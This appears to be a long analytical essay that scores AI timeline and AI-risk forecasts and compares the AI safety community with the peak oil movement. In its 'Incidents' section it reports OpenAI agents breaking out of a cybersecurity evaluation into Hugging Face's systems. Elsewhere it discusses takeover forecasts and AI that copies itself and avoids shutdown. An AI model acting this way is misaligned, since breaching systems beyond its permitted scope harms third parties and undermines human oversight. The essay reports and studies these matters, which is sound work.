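In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods that did not rely on task length. One uses revenue, and the other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo thought that AI had doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and put the Automated Coder in May 2028. The group's full model gave similar dates whichever of the three methods it used.

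The authors remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's forecast will be hard to score because almost any outcome in the next few years would be consistent with it.

### The November revision and the redacted report

On 5 November METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, says METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR found that since October 2025 the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with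 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If each contributes half and only the methods improve faster, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of new methods takes nine times the labour. Because good ideas then get harder to find, Cotra roughly guesses that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The company's staff informally estimated a twelvefold speed-up.

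Lifland and colleagues responded within a week by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and named the METR report as the biggest single reason. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's forecast moved further than Kokotajlo's, since his August median even for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI reduces METR's 1.9 to about 1.7, the figure the group used. A speed-up that large was very unlikely under their model, so they kept only the simulated futures that matched it. Those had a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. The filtered result deserves less weight because a model that predicted so poorly is probably wrong somewhere, and the few runs that matched may have done so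 for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to keep information from competitors. METR could say which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, and these include its reasons for crediting the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version.

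The public evidence supports a wide range of answers. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. By the same arithmetic, 1.4 would mean that AI had sped up progress by about 1.3 times, which is at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

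The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasters had been slow. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Forecasters can reasonably wait for an outside evaluator to confirm a company's claim about itself, but they should give the claim some weight in the meantime. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

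The group restated its old forecasts and gave reasons before any deadline had passed, which few of the forecasters in earlier sections did. But it changed milestones twice in under two years, which makes its record harder to follow. For example, readers can't use Lifland's November forecast of a superhuman researcher to work out how far his median for AGI has moved since January.

### How did other forecasters do?

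Although AI 2027 was too fast by its own assessment, nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

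In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. He says he assumed a pace midway between the pace before 2024 and the faster pace since. He also misjudged how scores grow. At a steady rate of progress, a model can go from 10% to 20% as quickly as from 2% to 4%. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave. For the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted.

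Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and they are not independent. If progress speeds up once, every forecast that assumed the old pace errs in the same direction. Dozens of such misses may reflect one mistake about the trend rather than a general habit of underestimating AI.

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives a less one-sided picture. At the start of 2025 it asked 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, to make predictions for the year. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

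| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
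| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's performance on tests well, but its revenue and the public's concern about it badly. Their revenue forecasts were off by half, and they expected three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, but correcting that figure would not have eliminated the error.

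The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A higher rating also reflects what OpenAI thinks its model could do and doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

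People who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate on these questions than people who expected them later. Some researchers with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but doubt that the scores mean much, so a year of good benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median expert said 3%. When the institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. But across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and energy,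 the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was. The superforecasters' errors are a reason to trust their AI timelines less, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is the right figure for extinction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader set of claims in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In one scorecard of eight claims, posted two years later, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The three on track concern how well models do office work, how fast computing power and algorithms improve, and how much companies invest. The wrong claim was that freely available models would fade, when they were only three to six months behind the best models. A reader correctly objected that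 the best models are still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner's argument that America could keep its lead by guarding its secrets requires a bigger gap.

It is too early to grade some of Aschenbrenner's claims, including those about an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage. The scorecard's author pointed out that this biases early scores towards concrete, numerical predictions, which come due before the strategic claims that matter more. Scores also go out of date quickly. Using figures from the spring, the scorecard put AI revenue well behind the $100 billion a year Aschenbrenner had sketched, but by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July.

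Company leaders look good in Todd's comparison, but one of their largest predictions will soon be tested. Anthropic has said it expects extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected events to clearly falsify this prediction by mid-2027. He also found it hard to tell what probability Anthropic meant, because only some of its statements suggested more than 50%. If the prediction fails, Anthropic will be able to choose which of those statements to treat as its forecast.

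### Incidents

Warnings about what people would do with AI have sometimes come too early. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People now use its much more capable successors for both purposes, so the general warning had some merit even though GPT-2 was a poor example of the danger.

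A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

AI safety researchers had warned for years that AI agents would find ways around the limits people set for them. The attack supports that warning, and it reached another company's systems outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power, because the agents had been given hacking tasks. In the example at the start of this section, the attack is evidence about the chance of losing control, while METR's report on Anthropic is evidence about when very capable AI will arrive. Cotra thought the report was much more important than the attack.

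None of the forecasters discussed here had published a probability for an attack like this one, so it is easy for people on any side to claim afterwards that it supports their view. People who fear catastrophe can say this is what they warned about, and others can say that the agents were caught and little harm resulted.

### Earlier claims about AI and doom

For most of the field's history, forecasters usually expected machine intelligence too early. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for an investigation by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing better machines in 1978, with explosive results. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. When researchers surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, 59% expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years,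 but no such machine existed by 2022.

Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the early hype. Critics often quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising in 1970 that a machine would match an average person "in from three to eight years". The line comes from a magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied having said it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main founder of the AI risk community, has also predicted dates that proved wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, he argued that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity unless somebody built a superintelligence first. In 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

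Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, collected these cases in a 2022 essay arguing that people deferred too much to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He added a more important one from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought then that a small team might build an AI that went from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. Garfinkel thought progress since the debate looked more gradual than Yudkowsky had expected and depended far more on enormous computing power.

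Several people replied that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures, and that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the oldest of them. Yudkowsky had also disowned everything he wrote before 2002, telling readers to treat it as someone else's work. That is a clearer retraction than Ehrlich or most peak oil writers made, and a good reason to give the nanotechnology forecast little weight now. The debate with Hanson is harder to set aside, because Yudkowsky kept the central idea he argued for in it. In 2017 he argued that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go better than any human within days, fitted his view better than Hanson's. One game is weak evidence, but the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. It built up over about a year, much more slowly than the jump Yudkowsky predicted, but nobody yet knows what happens when AI does all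 of the research.

In 2021 and 2022, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% and Christiano at most 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

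Yudkowsky had thought gold about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should have ended up about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had worked this out in advance. He also said that losing would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, which is a revision condition in the sense used earlier. Both men had thought gold unlikely, but they did much better than the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who gave it only 2.3%.

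The olympiad tested a view about how fast AI would improve, but Yudkowsky's best-known claim remains untested. He and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. The claim has no date, but Yudkowsky accepted a deadline in a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

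Christiano has since become more alarmed about the near future. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. A year without a takeover would count against that warning, but the strength of that evidence depends on the probability he meant by "potential".

### The sceptics' record

People who doubted that AI would improve quickly have forecast its capabilities poorly. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, and the cognitive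 scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Dan Luu, whose study of futurists came up earlier, also wrote *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* He picked Zitron as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same two periods, revenue grew by 15% and 23% at Google's parent company, and by 17% and 18% at Microsoft.

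Luu also checked Zitron's reasoning. Zitron's evidence for Meta's decline was an outside firm's estimate that Facebook had lost users, but Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall and its profits were rising. Zitron also blamed one executive for harming Google's search engine, but even if that were true, Google could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business.

The comparison has limits. Luu acknowledges that a company can be failing for a long time before it collapses, and Zitron gave no date. Luu also chose a single prominent writer, whom people read partly for his anger, so we can infer little from his record about sceptics who study how AI systems work. Most importantly, Zitron's predictions in that talk were about business. Meta's profits aren't evidence about whether advanced AI can be controlled, so his errors don't strengthen the case for catastrophe any more than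 Yudkowsky's early dates refute it.

Sceptics have been right so far about the wider economy. Todd and most of the forecasters he compared expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. The alarmed forecasters in the AI Digest survey overestimated how much the public would worry. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that AI would do very well on tests but barely change most people's working lives would have a good record, unless they also predicted that AI companies would struggle to find customers.

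## Is the AI risk community repeating the errors of peak oil, and what would prevent it?

Someone who underestimated AI's progress may still be right that the people warning about AI behave like the peak oil movement. Their warnings are reaching more people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that his post got over 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, got 6.1 million. By Fortune's count, more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

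### The critics' case

Recht makes the broadest attack in *The Doom Franchise*. He thinks computers give prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity", as World3's charts did for Ehrlich's argument about population. He borrows the science policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for such quantified forecasts, "technologies of hubris". Once a forecast makes a political choice look technical, people without the approved expertise lose their say in it, even when the choice will change their lives.

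Recht is also unimpressed by what *AI 2027* got right. He calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He says *AI 2027* drew on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, so it describes what companies with vast resources were already trying to build.

This is a good reason to give the authors less credit for foresight, but it weakens the comparison with peak oil, because nobody was spending trillions of dollars to make the oil run out. If rich companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people, it becomes more plausible that they will succeed. Recht himself says their desires are what should scare us.

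Gary Marcus accepts that many insiders are sincere. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he objects that they don't explain how a superintelligent AI could kill every human being, even if it wanted to take over. He has never seen a sophisticated answer to that question. His objection doesn't depend on how well AI does in tests, so AI's recent progress doesn't resolve it.

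He also thinks the warnings have backfired, because each one persuades investors that AI is powerful and deserves more money. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that the hype made the US government want the technology, and that people may ignore warnings when real AGI arrives. Valentine, a longtime member of the AI risk community, partly agrees. He thinks CFAR, an organisation that taught reasoning skills, arguably had its main effect by helping inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. But neither man can show how much investors would have spent without the warnings, and the companies' fast-growing revenue was also a reason to invest.

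Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the AI risk community's forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". As the previous section showed, that is false of its capability forecasts. Events have also weakened Marcus's own reasons for dismissing short timelines. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work. Within about a year, AI was solving important open problems in mathematics.

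Mock argues more convincingly about politics, saying that the forecasters worried about AI disobeying its makers but neglected how governments would use obedient AI. In Marcus's account, Anthropic's chief executive refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Peak oil forecasters also paid too little attention to how other people would respond.

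### Has the community cried wolf?

Someone has cried wolf only if they predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. Early in 2025 an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and none of the replies contained one. The search wasn't thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the advocate's followers were sympathetic. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of human extinction comes close, but it was about nanotechnology.

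Some demands for AI regulation now look premature. In 2023 one non-profit proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, arguing that they might pose an existential risk. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and no disaster had followed. The proposal wasn't a failed prediction, since people can reasonably ask for precautions against an unlikely danger, but an audience that hears only the warning may remember it as one.

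The advocate also said that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years, critics may fairly say that the community cried wolf.

Some officials dismissed warnings about AI before the evidence was complete. In late 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, found them still committed, though most now expected dangerous systems slightly later. The 2013 obituaries for peak oil also came before the evidence was complete, but falling oil prices soon supported them. In AI, the next year's evidence went against the officials' claims, and forecasters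 shortened their timelines again.

Both communities have also used Y2K in their defence. A peak oil writer complained in Resilience's *Peak Oil and the Curse of Cassandra* (2005) that people smirked at the mention of it. AI safety advocates say programmers prevented the disaster. Valentine expects a similar defence of *AI 2027*, whose supporters could say the scenario went viral and changed what happened. They will have a better case if they say in advance which actions would prevent the catastrophe and how outsiders could tell whether they had worked.

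### Where the likeness holds

Peak oil forecasts depended on the amount of recoverable oil, which nobody could measure. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, find a comparable weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one try, because they can correct an AI's mistakes only until it is strong enough to kill everyone, and after that any serious mistake is fatal. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI will pass through many stages before it is that strong. At one stage it might resemble Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. If developers can find and fix problems at each stage, they get many tries.

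The essay also criticises the theory for making no testable predictions about today's AI. One reader replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence now is weak evidence against the theory. If so, we can't test the theory until it may be too late to act on the result.

The Hugging Face attack fits Barnett and colleagues' view better, because a serious failure happened at an intermediate stage and investigators had time to study it. But intermediate stages help only if they last long enough for developers to learn from them. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that these stages may be short.

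Forecasts of AI capability make a different assumption, that technological progress will keep accelerating. The historian Henry Adams made the same assumption, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). He noticed in 1904 how fast coal output was doubling, turned this into a general law, and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think AI's transformation of society is inevitable have far more to prove than people who think it likely. Most of the forecasters in the previous section gave probabilities, so they have less to prove.

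The terms of predictions shift in AI too, much as peak oil writers narrowed their claims from oil to conventional oil. A reader of Valentine's proposal says AI safety advocates often cite a forecast that "weakly general AI" will arrive by January 2027 without explaining that this is a lower bar than human-level AI. Marcus makes a similar complaint about the AI industry, which he says now compares its systems with a drunk or distracted person instead of a scientist.

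Some of the community's leaders say their case never depended on the date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said AGI would deserve a great deal of work even if it were 30 years away. They are right that a distant danger can justify preparation. But Bart Anderson said much the same of peak oil, and in both movements predictions of near dates attracted much of the attention. Campaigners who recruit people by telling them they have three years can't reasonably call the date unimportant once it has passed.

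Greer blamed the peak oil movement for waiting for events to prove it right, and a climate campaigner sees the same temptation in AI safety. The campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), describes the reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Some people were shocked, others said that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the guardrails for a test, and then news coverage turned to other subjects. The essay explains this with the writer Roman Krznaric's view that a crisis brings rapid change only when there is also a disruptive movement and a set of ideas ready to use. AI safety has the ideas but no broad movement. When Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64% named job losses and 27% named rogue AI, which came last.

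AI safety advocates only partly resemble the peak oil movement here, because they haven't simply waited. California has passed an AI safety law and the European Union is putting its AI Act into effect, whereas the peak oil movement got little more than a congressional caucus and some city task forces.

### How the two communities treat critics

When Hemenway suggested that peak oil might bring unemployment and hardship instead of collapse, hundreds of people wrote to call him a naive optimist and a "cornucopian".

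The journalist Dylan Matthews had a milder version of this experience. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he recalls attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. He wrote an article worrying that AI was distracting them from poverty and animal welfare. Most of those he knew thought the article was very bad, and the organisers stopped holding the conference on the record for journalists. Eleven years later, he says he was clearly wrong to dismiss AI. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, but he now thinks they are worse at prediction than he believed.

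Few peak oil critics reached a similar conclusion. But Matthews now works for a major funder of AI safety, and he concedes only that AI was worth taking seriously, which doesn't settle how dangerous it is. A reader who had also underestimated AI's progress still doubted that the safety movement had made anyone safer.

Critics do get a hearing in the AI risk community. Someone reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the movement's own forum because he liked it, and Valentine's proposal drew long, mostly civil replies from well-known members. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* got a colder reception on LessWrong, the community's main website, where one reader called it very poor and another said its technical forecasts made no sense. Harsh replies like these can still be right. We also can't judge the community only by the critics who stayed to argue, because others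 may have left without writing anything.

### Where the likeness fails

*Lessons From Peak Oil* criticises forecasters for ignoring feedback. High prices helped counter the oil shortage, but feedback in AI speeds up progress, because better systems help researchers build still better ones and each success attracts more money. This is one reason AI capabilities have often exceeded forecasts. *Lessons From Peak Oil* also accuses AI pessimists of underrating people's ability to make the technology safe. That may be true, but AI's test scores don't measure this ability.

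A slowdown is still possible. Recht points out that exponential progress has required exponentially growing resources. One participant in the discussion of Valentine's proposal expects growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the economy by then. He thinks methods would then improve more slowly too, because companies find better ones largely by running more experiments.

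Many of the people building AI share the worry, whereas large oil companies such as ExxonMobil forecast decades of growth. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic, and Marcus says OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar statement. Coxon says executives soften their language for the press. Insiders know better than most people what their systems can do, and their testimony is good evidence that their fear is sincere. It is weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to take jobs building it and, as Marcus says, technical skill doesn't make someone an expert on how societies or wars work.

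Critics of AI forecasts also have less public evidence to check them against. Saudi Arabia kept details of its oil reserves secret, but anyone could follow world production, which eventually settled the argument about the predicted peak dates. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't test it the way Michael Lynch tested forecasts for British oil fields. Errors in either direction may therefore last longer.

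### Valentine's deadline

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, published in June 2025, Valentine asked members of the AI risk community to pause and question their focus on doom if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far. He wasn't asking anyone to give up that focus immediately.

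A friend of Valentine's had compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Valentine suspected that some people in the AI risk community were projecting older emotional pain onto AI, though he admitted that he might be wrong and that the idea was hard to test. He also made a practical argument that doesn't depend on that idea. Fear helps people escape a burning house, he wrote, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightened people wear themselves out. The community had spent about twenty years scaring people into giving money and recruiting others, with unclear results. He wanted it to describe a future worth aiming for.

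The main objection was that 2028 is too early. One commenter said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their forecasts. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, after the expected slowdown in computing power. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the dates in *AI 2027* and now saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Valentine answered that he mostly heard people worrying about the next few years. Another reader agreed that the public might have the same impression, because scenarios with near dates had attracted the most publicity.

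Other commenters questioned the logic. One pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that superintelligence is further off, but not much evidence about how dangerous it will be. Another thought Valentine had the order backwards, and that people should relax now and work hardest when the danger is close.

A larger problem is that Valentine's condition is too vague to use. He admitted he couldn't define "basically like it does today" and asked for help. If he meant AI's abilities, the condition already looks unlikely to be met, given the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration METR reported. But he also said he expected things to look ever more dire, and that the time to reconsider would be when there was more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. In almost any year without a catastrophe, there would be more evidence of direness than of doom, whether or not a catastrophe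 was coming.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that 2028 will look dire but pass without catastrophe if the danger is real, and a 95% chance if it isn't. Someone who began with a 50% belief in the danger should lower it only to 49% after seeing that outcome. Valentine asked what people could observe by 2028 that would show whether distress was distorting their judgement, but several of those who replied explained what would change their timelines instead. He had identified a real gap, and to make a deadline usable, people would have to specify what to measure and how far the result should change their minds.

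### What each remedy would fix

Revision conditions address the habit of moving a date without becoming any less confident. Paul Christiano set one when he said how much his forecast would change if he lost his disagreement over the mathematics olympiad. A commenter on Valentine's post offered a looser one. He expects uncontrolled superintelligence around 2035 and says he will revise heavily if AI has stalled by then. He has changed his mind in both directions before, dropping his early forecasts by about 2018 and returning to them after seeing GPT-3.5. The drawback of revision conditions is that forecasters may choose the wrong indicator and then have to follow it or explain why they won't.

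If forecasters predicted capability and harm separately, success at one would not lend credibility to the other. METR already assesses the two separately. But splitting a forecast into many steps can also mislead. If someone gives each of ten steps a 70% chance and multiplies them, the result is under 3%, which is too low if several of the steps tend to happen together. Campaigners may also dislike a message with several numbers.

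Public logs of changes make it harder to misremember a forecast or quietly redefine it. The AI Futures Project keeps one, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is another good example. In January, its author had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance for the harder one. By mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the mathematics olympiad and finished two Pokémon games, but nobody had documented it organising a child's birthday party unaided, and it was far from planning a wedding. The author judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted.

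The author also explained that this shouldn't automatically shorten the larger forecasts, because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Some results were also ambiguous. AI had produced proofs that might merit a top journal, but readers doubted it could write the papers. Admitting such problems gives opponents material to quote, as the AI Futures Project found when newspapers exaggerated the change in its forecast dates.

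Having outsiders score forecasts guards against forecasters grading their own work too generously. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored one year's survey, and AI Digest has run another for 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored its 2022 tournament, in which 38 of 172 questions had come due. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Anyone scoring AI forecasts should include such rules for comparison. Scoring is slow, however, and the tournament's next large batch of questions doesn't come due until 2030.

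If-then commitments let people prepare without first agreeing on a date. A company or government promises to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until outside experts have failed to get past its safeguards. A sceptic who thinks AI will never reach that level can agree, since the promise should then be a small burden. This addresses the peak oil movement's mistake of waiting for a crisis to make its case. Several AI companies have published policies of this kind, including Anthropic, whose warning threshold for AI research came up in the previous section.

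Conditional commitments are weak when the threshold is badly chosen or when the wrong party decides whether it has been met. A threshold set too low will trigger a false alarm, as the 2023 proposal for models above 10²³ calculations would have. A company that writes its own threshold can raise it or decide that its model falls just short. Protesters have asked chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else does, but one company's refusal would release all the others from that promise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that such hedged demands can rally only a limited number of people.

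### Eight weeks of argument

Sceptics and worried experts might also narrow their differences by questioning each other at length. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating with 11 people worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

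| | Sceptics (median) | Worried (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

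After the debate, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants said the debate wasn't what had changed their figures. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

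These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived, and trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if such abilities were found, and the worried group would relax somewhat if they weren't. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their minds, which suggests that people partly follow their group.

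One reader took the result as a strong sign that the case for doom is weak, since it had failed to persuade people chosen for their accuracy. However, superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the institute's 2022 tournament, which makes that argument less convincing. The worried participants may not be typical either, since they came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The institute's team later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The list of questions may be its most useful product, because each side can see from it what evidence the other would accept.

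### Turning a warning into a forecast

No one can show that the prediction "AI will soon escape control" is wrong, because it gives no date and doesn't specify which AI or what counts as escape. The entry in the table is a version that people could score. Its indicator comes from the debate between sceptics and worried experts, and its probabilities are invented.

| Part of the entry | What the forecaster writes in December 2026 |
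|---|---|
| Condition | Neither the United States nor China halts the training of leading models for more than six months before the end of 2028. If either does, the entry is void. |
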